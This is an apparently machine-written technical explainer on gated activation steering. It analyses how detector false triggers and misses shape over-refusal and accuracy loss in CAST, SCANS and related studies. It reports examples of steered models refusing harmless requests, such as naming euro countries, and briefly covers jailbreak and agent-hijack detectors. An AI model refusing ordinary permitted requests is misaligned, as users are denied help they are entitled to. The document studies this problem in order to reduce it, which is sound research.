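# Gated activation steering: false triggers, misses and what happens to benign tasks

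## How a gate passes on its detector's errors

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers before the last layer predicts the next word. Steering edits those numbers while the model runs. Researchers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, suppress hazardous knowledge or memorised passages, and flag questions that have no answer. Plain steering applies the edit to every input, including those the model already handles correctly. Gated activation steering adds a detector, which scores the input, and a gate, which applies the edit only when the score is high enough. Detectors make mistakes, and the damage depends on which inputs they misclassify.

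### A refusal vector and its gate

The usual recipe starts with contrasting examples. Someone runs the model on texts that show the wanted behaviour and on texts that do not, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, a direction in the space of activations. *GAPS* (2026), a recent paper on finer-grained gates, describes the typical vector in these terms. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compute a slightly different direction, the one along which their examples vary most, but they use it in the same way:

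$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at the layer, $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. Steering may have no effect if $\alpha$ is too small, and it ruins the text if $\alpha$ is too large.

To get a refusal vector, Lee and colleagues paired ordinary instructions with the opening of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and with the opening of a compliant reply ("Sure! Let me"). They then asked Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, a small chat model, to name two countries that use the euro. With the vector added, the model replied that, as an AI language model, it could not provide the information. The formula adds the same $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ to the activations for every request, so it moves the model towards refusal on both a question about currency and a request to glorify suicide.

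A gate puts a switch in front of the vector:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + g(x)\,\alpha\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A condition detector produces the score $s(x)$, and $\theta$ is the threshold. The detector may be a similarity measure (as in CAST, Lee and colleagues' method), a linear probe on the activations or a separate classifier. With the gate in place, Qwen answered the euro question again, but it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country. A closed gate leaves the model unsteered, so the model still makes its usual errors.

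In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) steered Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that processes text through a recurrent state instead of attention. They measured over-refusal, the refusal of requests that should get an answer, on safe prompts worded to sound harmful. The unsteered model refused 12% of these prompts. Applying the refusal direction all the time raised this to 86%, while applying it only when a gate triggered brought it back to 12%. However, the prompts resembled the detector's training data, and that similarity matters a good deal.

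### From detector errors to model behaviour

A target input is one on which the designer wants steering to act, and a benign input is one on which the model should behave as if unsteered. The gate errs by firing on a benign input (a false trigger) or by not firing on a target input (a miss). The false-trigger rate is the share of benign inputs on which the gate fires. Recall is the share of target inputs on which it fires, so the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of firings that occur on target inputs.

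Now suppose that the gate acts once per prompt, as Bosco and Srinivasan's does: the detector scores the prompt, and the decision holds for the whole reply. For a benign prompt $x$, let $\Delta(x)$ be the harm that steering would do to the reply, for instance the rise in the probability of a refusal. If the gate fires, the user gets the steered model and suffers $\Delta(x)$. If it stays closed, the user gets the unsteered model and suffers nothing. The harm is therefore $g(x)\Delta(x)$, and its average over benign prompts is

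$$\text{benign cost} = \mathbb{E}[g\,\Delta] = \Pr(g=1)\times\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid g=1].$$

The average harm across benign prompts equals the false-trigger rate times the average harm of steering among the benign prompts that triggered the gate. This is exact for any detector, vector or measure of harm, on two conditions. First, the gate has to decide only once, since a gate that decides at every token has many chances to err within one reply, and its errors accumulate. Second, a closed gate has to leave the model's computation unchanged. The second condition can fail when steering uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a learned code that rewrites activations as a few active "features". In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steer by clamping one feature to a fixed high value. Passing Phi-3 Mini's activations through the SAE without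 any steering lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 68.80% to 66.46%. Their gated version bypasses the SAE on prompts that it classifies as safe.

Bosco and Srinivasan's figures allow a check. On OR-Bench-hard, a tougher set of harmless prompts, the unsteered model refused 32.5%, the detector flagged 21%, and the gated model refused 46.3%. The benign cost was 13.8 points, so the average harm per flagged prompt comes to 13.8 / 0.21, or about 66 points. Yet the steered model refused 94% of the flagged prompts. The two figures fit together only if the unsteered model was already refusing about 28% of them, and for those prompts a false trigger made no difference. A second comparison in the paper gives nearly the same answer: replacing steering with a canned refusal whenever the detector fired raised over-refusal to 47.5%, which implies that the unsteered model was refusing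 about 29% of the flagged prompts. (The percentages would fit a test set as small as 80 prompts with 17 flagged, so the 66 points are a rough estimate.)

It is tempting to shorten the calculation and multiply the false-trigger rate by the average harm of always-on steering, which most papers report. The shortcut fails whenever triggering and harm go together. Writing $f$ for the false-trigger rate and $\bar\Delta$ for the average harm over all benign prompts,

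$$\mathbb{E}[g\,\Delta] = f\,\bar\Delta + \operatorname{Cov}(g,\Delta).$$

A borderline prompt may be more likely both to trigger the gate and to draw a refusal from the steered model, which makes the covariance positive. For example, if the gate fires on 1% of 900 ordinary benign prompts and 20% of 100 borderline ones, it produces 29 false triggers. If steering adds a refusal in 50% of ordinary cases and 90% of borderline cases, those triggers cause 4.5 + 18 = 22.5 extra refusals. Multiplying 29 by the average harm over all 1,000 prompts, 54%, gives only 15.7, an underestimate of nearly a third. The covariance can also be negative, because the unsteered model may already refuse some borderline prompts, and steering can't add a refusal to those. The only safe way to find out which effect is larger is to run the steered and unsteered models on the flagged prompts.

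Misses obey the same algebra. Let $G(x)$ be the gain that steering would bring on a target input. Then

$$\text{effect lost} = \text{miss rate}\times\mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{missed}], \qquad \text{retained effect} = 1 - \text{miss rate}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{missed}]}{\mathbb{E}[G]}.$$

Retained effect, the gated gain divided by the always-on gain, equals recall only if steering would have helped the missed inputs as much as it helps target inputs on average. O'Brien and colleagues found that always-on steering raised Phi-3 Mini's refusals of unsafe prompts by 37.69 points, while steering behind a prompt classifier raised them by 27.57, so the gate retained 73% of the effect. They attribute the shortfall to unsafe prompts that the classifier labeled as safe. But the classifier's recall was not necessarily 73%, because the unsteered model already refused 58% of the unsafe prompts,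 and missing one of those may not change the model's response to it from a refusal.

### Rare targets

Neither formula contains the share of target inputs in the traffic. Precision does depend on it, and heavily. If $\pi$ is that share, $r$ is recall and $f$ the false-trigger rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If a gate with 90% recall and a 2% false-trigger rate runs on 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are targets, it fires on 90 of the 100 target prompts and 198 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its precision is therefore 90/288, or about 31%. On a balanced test set of 5,000 target and 5,000 benign prompts, the same gate fires correctly 4,500 times and wrongly 100 times, so its precision is about 98%.

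*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) and *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring models, both apply this formula to real detectors. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

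Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when harmless cases dominate, a detector can have high accuracy while missing much of the risk. In the example above, the gate is right on 97.9% of prompts, while one that never fires would be right on 99%.

Low precision alone doesn't make a gate bad, though. In Abbasi and colleagues' setting, each alert goes to an analyst, who will stop reading after too many alerts with twelve false alarms per real one. A steering gate has no analyst, and its false triggers affect individual users. With a 2% false-trigger rate, 98% of benign users notice nothing, whether precision is 31% or 98%. The share of targets does matter when comparing the gate's total good with its total harm. In the 10,000-prompt example, there are 90 helpful firings and 198 harmful ones, so the gate is at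 least as good as no steering only if a correct firing does, on average, at least 2.2 times as much good as a false trigger does harm. A gate for refusing requests for weapon-making instructions may easily meet that condition, but a gate for a milder behaviour may not.

### Choosing and judging a threshold

A single detector yields a whole family of gates, one for each threshold. A common way to pick one is to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and Lee and colleagues did so for CAST. Because F1 contains precision, the best threshold depends on how common targets are in the data used for the search. Compare the gate above with a stricter setting that has 75% recall and a 0.2% false-trigger rate:

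| Threshold | Precision, 1% targets | F1, 1% targets | Precision, balanced set | F1, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (90% recall, 2% false triggers) | 31% | 0.46 | 98% | 0.94 |
| Strict (75% recall, 0.2% false triggers) | 79% | 0.77 | 99.7% | 0.86 |

The loose threshold has the higher F1 on balanced data, but the strict one has a much higher F1 where targets are rare. Lee and colleagues paired every harmful training prompt with a harmless one and tested on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, so their choice of threshold suits their test set. If the same threshold were used on ordinary chatbot traffic, it would be tuned for data in which about half the prompts are harmful.

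A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this problem because it plots recall against the false-trigger rate as the threshold moves, and neither quantity depends on how common targets are. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random target input scores above a random benign one. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations, points out that a ranking of tools by their detection and false-positive rates holds at any base rate, but their precision changes with the base rate. At a 2% base rate, one of the models it tested had a precision of 4.0%.

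AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a jailbreak detector that had an AUROC of 0.918 against one family of attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold set for 5% false positives. On average, an attack prompt scored higher than about 92% of harmless prompts, but almost none scored above the threshold, which only the top 5% of harmless prompts exceeded.

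Precision–recall curves plot precision instead of the false-trigger rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of safety and hallucination detectors, recommends them when negatives dominate, because ROC curves can then make a detector look better than it is. However, precision depends on the share of targets in the test set, so areas under precision–recall curves cannot be compared directly between test sets with different mixes. Abbasi and colleagues note that the preference for these curves is disputed, and they report the areas under both kinds of curve. *Reasoning's Razor* also advises judging a detector at the threshold it will run at, which is more useful advice for a gate.

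These curves describe only the detector, not the steering. A more direct plot puts harm to benign tasks on the horizontal axis and the gain on target inputs on the vertical axis, with a point for each threshold. At the highest threshold, the gate never fires, so the curve starts at the origin, which represents the unsteered model. At the lowest, it always fires, so the curve ends at always-on steering. The height of a point divided by the height of that endpoint is the retained effect. If steering did equal harm to every benign prompt and equal good to every target, the plot would be the ROC curve with its axes rescaled. Any other difference from the ROC curve comes from which inputs the gate fires on. For example, two detectors with identical ROC curves can do quite different amounts of harm to benign tasks if the false triggers of one fall on prompts that the model refuses anyway. The plot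 can also include always-on steering at reduced strength, an alternative that needs no detector.

### Refusals, wrong answers and broken text

The horizontal axis of that plot could show any of several effects. The most visible is over-refusal. Another is any drop in task accuracy, which researchers measure with benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A third is any loss of fluency, which they measure by perplexity (higher when the text is less predictable to a language model) or by having a judge rate coherence.

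These side effects do not rise and fall together. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini to the highest value tested in their main experiments, accuracy fell from 82.50% to 35.56% on GSM8K and from 68.80% to 35.98% on MMLU. They looked for refusals in the benchmark answers and found none. The model was attempting the questions but getting them wrong, and on MMLU it had become strongly biased toward option C. Clamping a feature related to philosophy, which has no obvious connection to refusal, could lower accuracy even further. The loss therefore does not seem to come from excess caution. Pushing activations far from their usual range seems to disturb whatever else the later layers compute from them, though O'Brien and colleagues say they cannot offer a mechanism.

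In their results for another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, clamping one feature to 2.5 lowered refusals on the safe prompts of XSTest from 8.0% to 5.2%, but it also lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.85% to 38.89%. At a clamp of 4, the refusal rate was again 8.0%, while GSM8K accuracy was 0.15%. Someone who measured only over-refusal on XSTest would have seen no harm from that setting. The grading may partly explain why the refusal rate didn't rise, since the judge's instructions for XSTest counted any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate. On safe prompts from the Wild Guard benchmark, refusals did rise at that clamp, from about 3% to 31%.

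Incoherent text can be mistaken for an improvement. When Bosco and Srinivasan raised the steering strength beyond the point at which their model stayed coherent, it produced repetitive nonsense. Their keyword check did not recognise this as refusal, so measured over-refusal went down. For this reason, they report only the coherent setting. Fluent text can also be a failure, as with the refusal to name two euro countries. Perplexity can miss incoherent text too, because a phrase repeated in a loop is highly predictable.

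The identity holds separately for each kind of side effect, with its own average harm and, if the test prompts differ, its own false-trigger rate. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector never fired on MMLU, so the gated model's MMLU score had to match the unsteered one. This is a merit of the gate, but the score doesn't show what happens on prompts where the detector does fire, and the same gate raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 13.8 points. Other gates do misfire on ordinary tasks. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for redirecting harmful requests to constructive alternatives, compares earlier steering methods on benign benchmarks and finds the worst losses in mathematics, which it links to steering that switched on when it should not have.

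### Easy and hard benign prompts

Hard benign prompts are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" A detector trained to separate requests for violence from requests for recipes may well flag this question because it mentions killing. A detector's score reflects whatever distinguished the two classes in its training data, which may be intent but may also be vocabulary, topic or format. Easy benign prompts differ from harmful ones in all of these and score far below the threshold, while hard ones differ only in intent and score near it.

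Abbasi and colleagues found that, at one fixed threshold, the detector with a precision of 0.076 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard ones. Its overall false-trigger rate of 19.2% was an average of the two, weighted by a test set in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard. A different mix would change that rate and, with it, the precision. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 with only ordinary harmless sessions and 0.039 with only hard ones.

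How hard a test set is also depends on the detector's training data. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector flagged 21% of prompts in OR-Bench-hard but almost none of XSTest's safe prompts, even though those are full of alarming words. They had trained it on prompts like XSTest's and concede that this makes XSTest a weak test. They also wrapped harmless prompts in jailbreak-style templates, and the detector flagged 78% of them. After they added wrapped harmless prompts to the training data, it flagged none.

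A gate's false-trigger rate depends on which benign prompts it receives. Tehabsim and colleagues used a curated collection of instructions to set one detector's threshold so that it should flag 5% of harmless prompts. It flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

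## Selective refusal in CAST, and the reverse case in SCANS

CAST introduced the condition vector, a direction in activation space used only to detect a kind of prompt. Lee and colleagues released the method in 2024 and presented it as a spotlight paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They tested it on seven open chat models with 1.8 to 32 billion parameters. The models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results come from models that are several generations old.

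### How CAST's gate works

CAST needs a refusal vector and a condition vector at each layer. To build the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests, with 100 pairs of refusing and compliant openings. For the condition vector, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of the 45 categories in Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. They paired each harmful prompt with a random Alpaca instruction, averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, and extracted the direction as they did for the refusal vector.

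The gate compares the prompt's activations $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer with their projection onto the condition vector $\mathbf{c}$:

$$s(x) = \cos(\mathbf{h}, \operatorname{proj}_{\mathbf{c}}\mathbf{h}) = \frac{|\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{c}|}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert}, \qquad \operatorname{proj}_{\mathbf{c}}\mathbf{h} = \frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{c}}\,\mathbf{c}$$

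The projection is a multiple of $\mathbf{c}$, so the score is the absolute value of the cosine between $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through tanh, which makes the score behave more predictably. Harmful prompts may score higher or lower than harmless ones, depending on the model and the layer, so the direction of the comparison has to be determined from data. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, harmful prompts line up with the "harmful" vector less than harmless prompts do, so the gate fires when the score at layer 7 falls below 0.048.

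A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison together. It scores the training prompts at each layer in the first half of the model, classifies them under every combination of settings, and keeps the combination with the highest F1. The gate then checks each new prompt once, while the model first processes it. If the condition holds, CAST adds the refusal vector at every token of the reply. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which aims for selective refusal by editing weights instead, re-implemented CAST as a baseline with the same prompt-only check and F1 search. CAST meets both conditions of the benign-cost formula because it makes one decision per reply and leaves the model unchanged when the gate is closed.

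### Results on seven models

Lee and colleagues took their 450 harmful test prompts from Sorry-Bench and their 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The refusal rates below are percentages, in the order unsteered / always-on / gated. The last two columns are estimates calculated from those rates.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Implied recall | Implied false-trigger rate |
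|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.78 / 100.00 / 90.67 | 0.00 / 96.40 / 2.20 | 83% | 2.3% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.22 / 77.11 / 69.78 | 0.60 / 46.00 / 1.80 | 76% | 2.6% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.11 / 93.33 / 86.22 | 5.20 / 89.60 / 6.00 | 82% | 0.9% |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.78 / 99.33 / 88.22 | 0.20 / 94.80 / 6.80 | 83% | 7.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.33 / 98.00 / 83.33 | 1.00 / 91.80 / 2.40 | 81% | 1.5% |
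| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.78 / 99.11 / 83.33 | 2.40 / 98.60 / 3.00 | 78% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.67 / 84.44 / 86.67 | 3.00 / 80.60 / 3.20 | 159% | 0.3% |

Always-on steering made six of the seven models refuse at least 80% of harmless requests. With the gate, no model refused more than 6.8% of them, and most kept roughly four-fifths of the refusals that steering had added on harmful prompts. The safety-trained Llama 2 Chat 13B refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. The gated 1.8B model did slightly better on both measures.

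### Working back to recall and false triggers

Lee and colleagues report how often the gated models refused, but not how often the gates fired on the test prompts. The firing rates can be estimated by assuming that steering has the same average effect on flagged and unflagged prompts. For Qwen 1.5 1.8B that gives

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{90.67 - 45.78}{100 - 45.78} = \frac{44.89}{54.22} \approx 83\%, \qquad \text{false-trigger rate} \approx \frac{2.20 - 0}{96.40 - 0} \approx 2.3\%.$$

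In prompt counts, the unsteered model refused 206 of the 450 harmful prompts and answered the other 244. Always-on steering produced a refusal on all 450. If the model gives the same reply each time, a flagged prompt always ends in a refusal, so the 42 harmful prompts that the gated model didn't refuse must all be misses. The gate therefore caught 202 of the 244 prompts that the model would otherwise have answered, or 83%. It may have missed none or all of the 206 that the model refused anyway, so its recall over the whole test set could be anywhere between 45% and 91%. The 83% is more useful because it covers exactly the prompts on which a miss changes the outcome.

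The range is narrower for harmless prompts. The gated model refused 11 of the 500, so the gate fired on at least 11. It may also have fired on some of the 18 prompts that the model didn't refuse even with always-on steering, so the false-trigger rate is between 2.2% and 5.8%. The range is much wider for Danube 3, whose refusal vector is weak. Always-on steering made it refuse only 46% of harmless prompts, so the gate could have fired on many others without causing a refusal.

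The assumption fails for Qwen 1.5 32B. The gated model refused 390 harmful prompts and the always-on model 380, so the formula gives an impossible recall of 159%. The two set-ups treat flagged prompts identically, so the difference must come from the unflagged ones, where the model refused ten more without steering. This is probably because the unsteered model already refused 81% of the harmful prompts. Always-on steering made it refuse harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates (84% and 81%), so it could add few refusals of harmful prompts but could disrupt many existing ones. Random variation between runs could also explain a gap of ten prompts. Always-on steering is a poor upper bound for measuring a gate's recall when the model already refuses well.

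### Problems with the test

The harmless prompts were very easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. Examples from Alpaca include a question about which continent Tunisia is on and a request for two questions about computer networking, neither of which resembles the insults, crimes and hate speech in the harmful set. The two sets come from different sources, so they may also be distinguishable by style and length. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that averaging activations over all tokens may introduce length-related biases.

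The harmful test prompts may also have been too similar to the training prompts. To build the training set, Lee and colleagues had another language model, Mixtral 8x7B, write variations on the prompts in Sorry-Bench and told it to keep the sentence format similar. They call the 450 test prompts unseen, but they describe generating variations for each prompt in the benchmark. If they didn't set the test prompts aside first, the gate was tuned on close variations of the prompts it was tested on.

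A separate experiment in the paper controls better for style. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca prompts to fit five categories, including crime planning and health consultation, so that "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist". They could still induce refusal for one category at a time, which is decent evidence that condition vectors can detect subject matter. But the gate worked less well on categories close in meaning to the others. When they made a model refuse everything outside a chosen category, the restriction held better for hate speech, which is more distinct in meaning, than for legal opinions.

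The refusal judge is another source of error. It counted a reply as a refusal if a trained classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "sorry" and "language model", but also "harm", "violence", "illegal" and "consequences". A reply that fully complies with a request for a violent story could easily contain one of those words. This seems to have mattered little on harmless prompts, since none of the 500 unsteered replies from Qwen 1.8B counted as a refusal. On harmful prompts, it probably inflated the refusal rates under all three conditions. Qwen may have answered some of the 206 prompts it seemed to refuse on its own. If so, the gate missed more than 42 prompts that Qwen would not have refused without steering.

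The settings also vary a lot from model to model. The threshold is 0.031 for Qwen 1.8B, at layer 8, and 0.558 for Zephyr, at layer 2. Four of the gates fire above their threshold and three below it. Lee and colleagues say that no search range suits every model, so each new model needs its own labelled prompts and search. A threshold that separates Sorry-Bench from Alpaca may also misclassify a third kind of prompt. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST's gate treated most maths problems as harmful on Llama 3.1 8B, and that accuracy on two maths benchmarks fell to 0% on every model tested.

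Lee and colleagues could not have seen that failure because they measured only refusal rates, with no test of accuracy or fluency in the paper or its appendices. Alpaca prompts also give little idea of how often the gate would fire on mathematics, code or long documents.

### CAST on harder prompts

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), an independent re-test, fills some of these gaps. It started with 50 prompts per model that had drawn harmful help from that model. Mistral Large, a language model, wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten similar but harmless prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five that reuse its alarming words. WildGuard, a safety classifier, judged which replies were refusals and agreed with human annotators on 92.6% of a sample. The always-on and gated versions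 used the same refusal vector and strength, so any difference between them comes from the gate.

The results below are again in percent, in the order unsteered / always-on / gated, with scores for harmless prompts converted to refusal rates. The last column gives the change in MMLU accuracy, in points, for always-on and gated steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours refused | Change in MMLU |
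|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 95.6 / 82.5 | 1.4 / 33.2 / 17.6 | −20.8 / −3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 89.9 / 67.5 | 0.8 / 36.8 / 8.6 | −21.6 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 88.4 / 81.5 | 2.9 / 52.2 / 29.2 | −6.2 / −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 87.1 / 58.5 | 1.2 / 71.6 / 23.2 | −17.2 / −0.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 62.5 / 44.6 | 1.4 / 5.5 / 5.4 | not reported |

The gate is worth having here, but it is far less selective than it looked on Alpaca. It retains between 58% (Gemma) and 88% (Llama 3.1) of steering's effect. In Lee and colleagues' test, between 0.3% and 7% of the over-refusal caused by always-on steering remained after gating, but on these neighbours between a fifth and a half remained in the four smaller models. On the much larger Llama 4 Scout (109 billion parameters), the gate removed almost none of it, though always-on steering had added only about 4 points of over-refusal.

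A badly chosen threshold is probably not the main cause, because Canesse and colleagues chose it by F1 on validation prompts that included harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. But they computed the condition vector as Lee and colleagues had, by contrasting harmful prompts with Alpaca instructions. These are easy to tell apart, so the resulting direction may contain too little information about intent for any threshold to separate the hard cases. The gated Llama 3.1 model wrongly refused mainly prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request, while the gated Gemma model wrongly refused mainly prompts that shared the words of one.

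Refusal rates also depend on which generator writes the harmless prompts. When Canesse and colleagues used GPT-4o instead, refusals of harmless prompts under CAST rose from 29.2% to 39.4% on Llama 3.1 and from 23.2% to 33.6% on Gemma. They describe the differences between the two generators as marginal. That is fair for the overall ranking of the methods they compared, but an increase of about ten percentage points is large for a gate meant to prevent over-refusal.

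The MMLU column measures accuracy, which Lee and colleagues did not test. Gating removes at least four-fifths of the accuracy loss from always-on steering on all four models, but the remaining 3.4-point drop on Qwen 2.5 means the gate was firing on exam questions. Exam scores and over-refusal could diverge, as with Bosco and Srinivasan's gate. Llama 3.1 lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, but its refusals of harmless neighbours rose by 26.3 points.

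### SCANS and the cost of weakening refusal

Adding a refusal vector makes a model more cautious, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues used subtraction to remove refusals from chosen categories of prompt. In *SCANS* (2024), Cao, Yang and Zhao applied the same idea to over-refusal. For instance, Llama 2 7B Chat refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, saying it could not help to harm any living thing, including lights, whereas with SCANS it suggested using the light switch.

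The effects of a gate's errors depend on whether it adds or subtracts refusal. When a gate adds refusal, a false trigger denies a harmless user an answer, and a miss leaves the model to respond to a harmful prompt as it would without steering. When a gate subtracts refusal, it is meant to act on harmless prompts that the model would wrongly refuse. A miss leaves the wrongful refusal in place, which is annoying, but a false trigger on a harmful prompt can remove a refusal that the model would have given, making it less safe than it was without steering.

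SCANS raises the stakes further because it has no closed position. It steers every prompt one way or the other:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \sigma(x)\,\alpha\,\mathbf{v}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } s(x) < \theta \\ +1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the refusal vector, which Cao and colleagues computed from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions. A low score $s(x)$ means the prompt looks harmless. If a harmless prompt scores above the threshold, SCANS steers the model towards refusal instead of leaving it unsteered.

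Cao and colleagues choose the sign by measuring how the activations change when a compliant word such as "Sure" is added to the end of the question. They don't use the question's activations alone because, when the model is about to refuse a harmless question, these may look much like the activations for a harmful one. The idea is that agreeing to a harmful request changes the activations differently from agreeing to a harmless one. For each prompt, they subtract the activations at the end of the extended text from those at the last token of the question, and treat the difference as the prompt's signature. The score is the cosine similarity between this signature and the average signature of the 64 harmful questions, averaged over a range of layers.

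Across two Llama 2 and two Vicuna chat models, SCANS cut average refusals of safe prompts from 32.5% to 7.8% on XSTest and from 28.1% to 1.8% on OKTest, another set of harmless questions with alarming words. Refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts also fell, from 96.4% to 92.9%. Cao and colleagues cite AdvBench, a set of harmful requests on which average refusals stayed at 99.2%, as evidence that SCANS has almost no influence on safety. XSTest is the better test because the harmful questions used to build both the refusal vector and the reference signature came from AdvBench.

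XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Without steering, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 145 of the safe prompts and all 200 unsafe ones. With SCANS, it refused 23 and 187, so steering prevented 122 needless refusals but also 13 proper ones. Most of the remaining errors probably come from the classifier. An appendix to the extended version of *SCANS* (2024) gives the classifier a precision of 0.875 and a recall of 0.950 for unsafe prompts on XSTest, which means it classed about 27 safe prompts as unsafe and 10 unsafe prompts as safe. These counts are close to the 23 needless refusals and 13 missed ones. The appendix also lists misclassification as the method's main limitation.

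With SCANS, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused fewer safe prompts (4.0%, down from 13.6%) and more unsafe ones (95.6%, up from 90.0%). Llama 2 already refused every unsafe prompt in XSTest, so any error there could only reduce its refusals. A model that sometimes complies with harmful requests can refuse more of them when SCANS adds the refusal vector.

### Where to set the threshold in SCANS

Moving the threshold shows the exchange between the two errors. For Llama 2 7B Chat on XSTest, Cao and colleagues found:

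| Threshold | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.60 | 65.2% | 100.0% |
| 0.65 | 46.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% |

At 0.60 the model refuses more safe prompts than it did without steering. Leaving misclassified prompts unsteered would not cause this increase, so it must come from steering towards refusal.

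Cao and colleagues chose 0.75, which gave the highest share of correctly handled prompts across their benchmarks. By that measure, a needless refusal is as bad as answering a harmful request. Lowering it to 0.70 adds 60 needless refusals on XSTest and recovers 12 refusals of unsafe prompts, or five needless refusals for each harmful request stopped. The lower value is the better choice for anyone who thinks answering a harmful request is more than five times as bad as a needless refusal, at least on XSTest, where harmful requests are far more common than in ordinary traffic.

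They made this choice on the same benchmarks they used for their headline results, so the reported balance is somewhat flattering. For Vicuna 7B, they also varied the steering strength by benchmark, using $\alpha = 3.5$ on XSTest and OKTest, 2.5 on one set of harmful questions and 1.5 on AdvBench. A deployed model would need a single setting, since nobody can know which benchmark a user's question resembles.

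Steering every input also reduces fluency and accuracy. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose from 7.76 to 9.32 for Llama 2 7B and from 7.34 to 11.53 for Vicuna 7B. The increases for the 13B versions were smaller, at 0.43 and 0.70. MMLU accuracy fell from 47.2% to 40.5% for Llama 2 7B but by less than a point for both 13B models. Encyclopedia text and exam questions don't require a change in refusal, so a gate that can turn steering off could have left them unsteered. Cao and colleagues did not report results for subtracting the refusal vector from every prompt, so it is unknown how much of that effect their gate retains.

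On OR-Bench-hard, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 91.1% of the harmless prompts without steering and still refused 60.2% with SCANS. It refused all of the benchmark's toxic prompts, so safety did not suffer. The classifier may have misclassified most of the hard prompts as harmful, or it may have classified them correctly but the subtraction was too weak to overcome the model's refusal. The first problem would need a better detector and the second would need stronger steering, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show which occurred.

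## A prompt classifier as the gate for refusal steering in Phi-3 Mini

Lee and colleagues measured only refusals when they tested CAST. In a study released in 2024 and revised in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues also measured exam accuracy, using Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They compared the model unsteered, steered on every input, and steered only when a gate triggered. Their gate is a separate language model that labels each prompt safe or unsafe. Unlike CAST's gate, it doesn't use the steered model's activations.

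### Clamping feature 22373

An SAE's encoder converts the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer into a long list of feature values $\mathbf{z}$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder converts the list back into activations by multiplying each value by that feature's direction and adding up the results. O'Brien and colleagues trained their SAE on the output of Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer. The SAE has 24,576 features, at most 32 of which are active at once.

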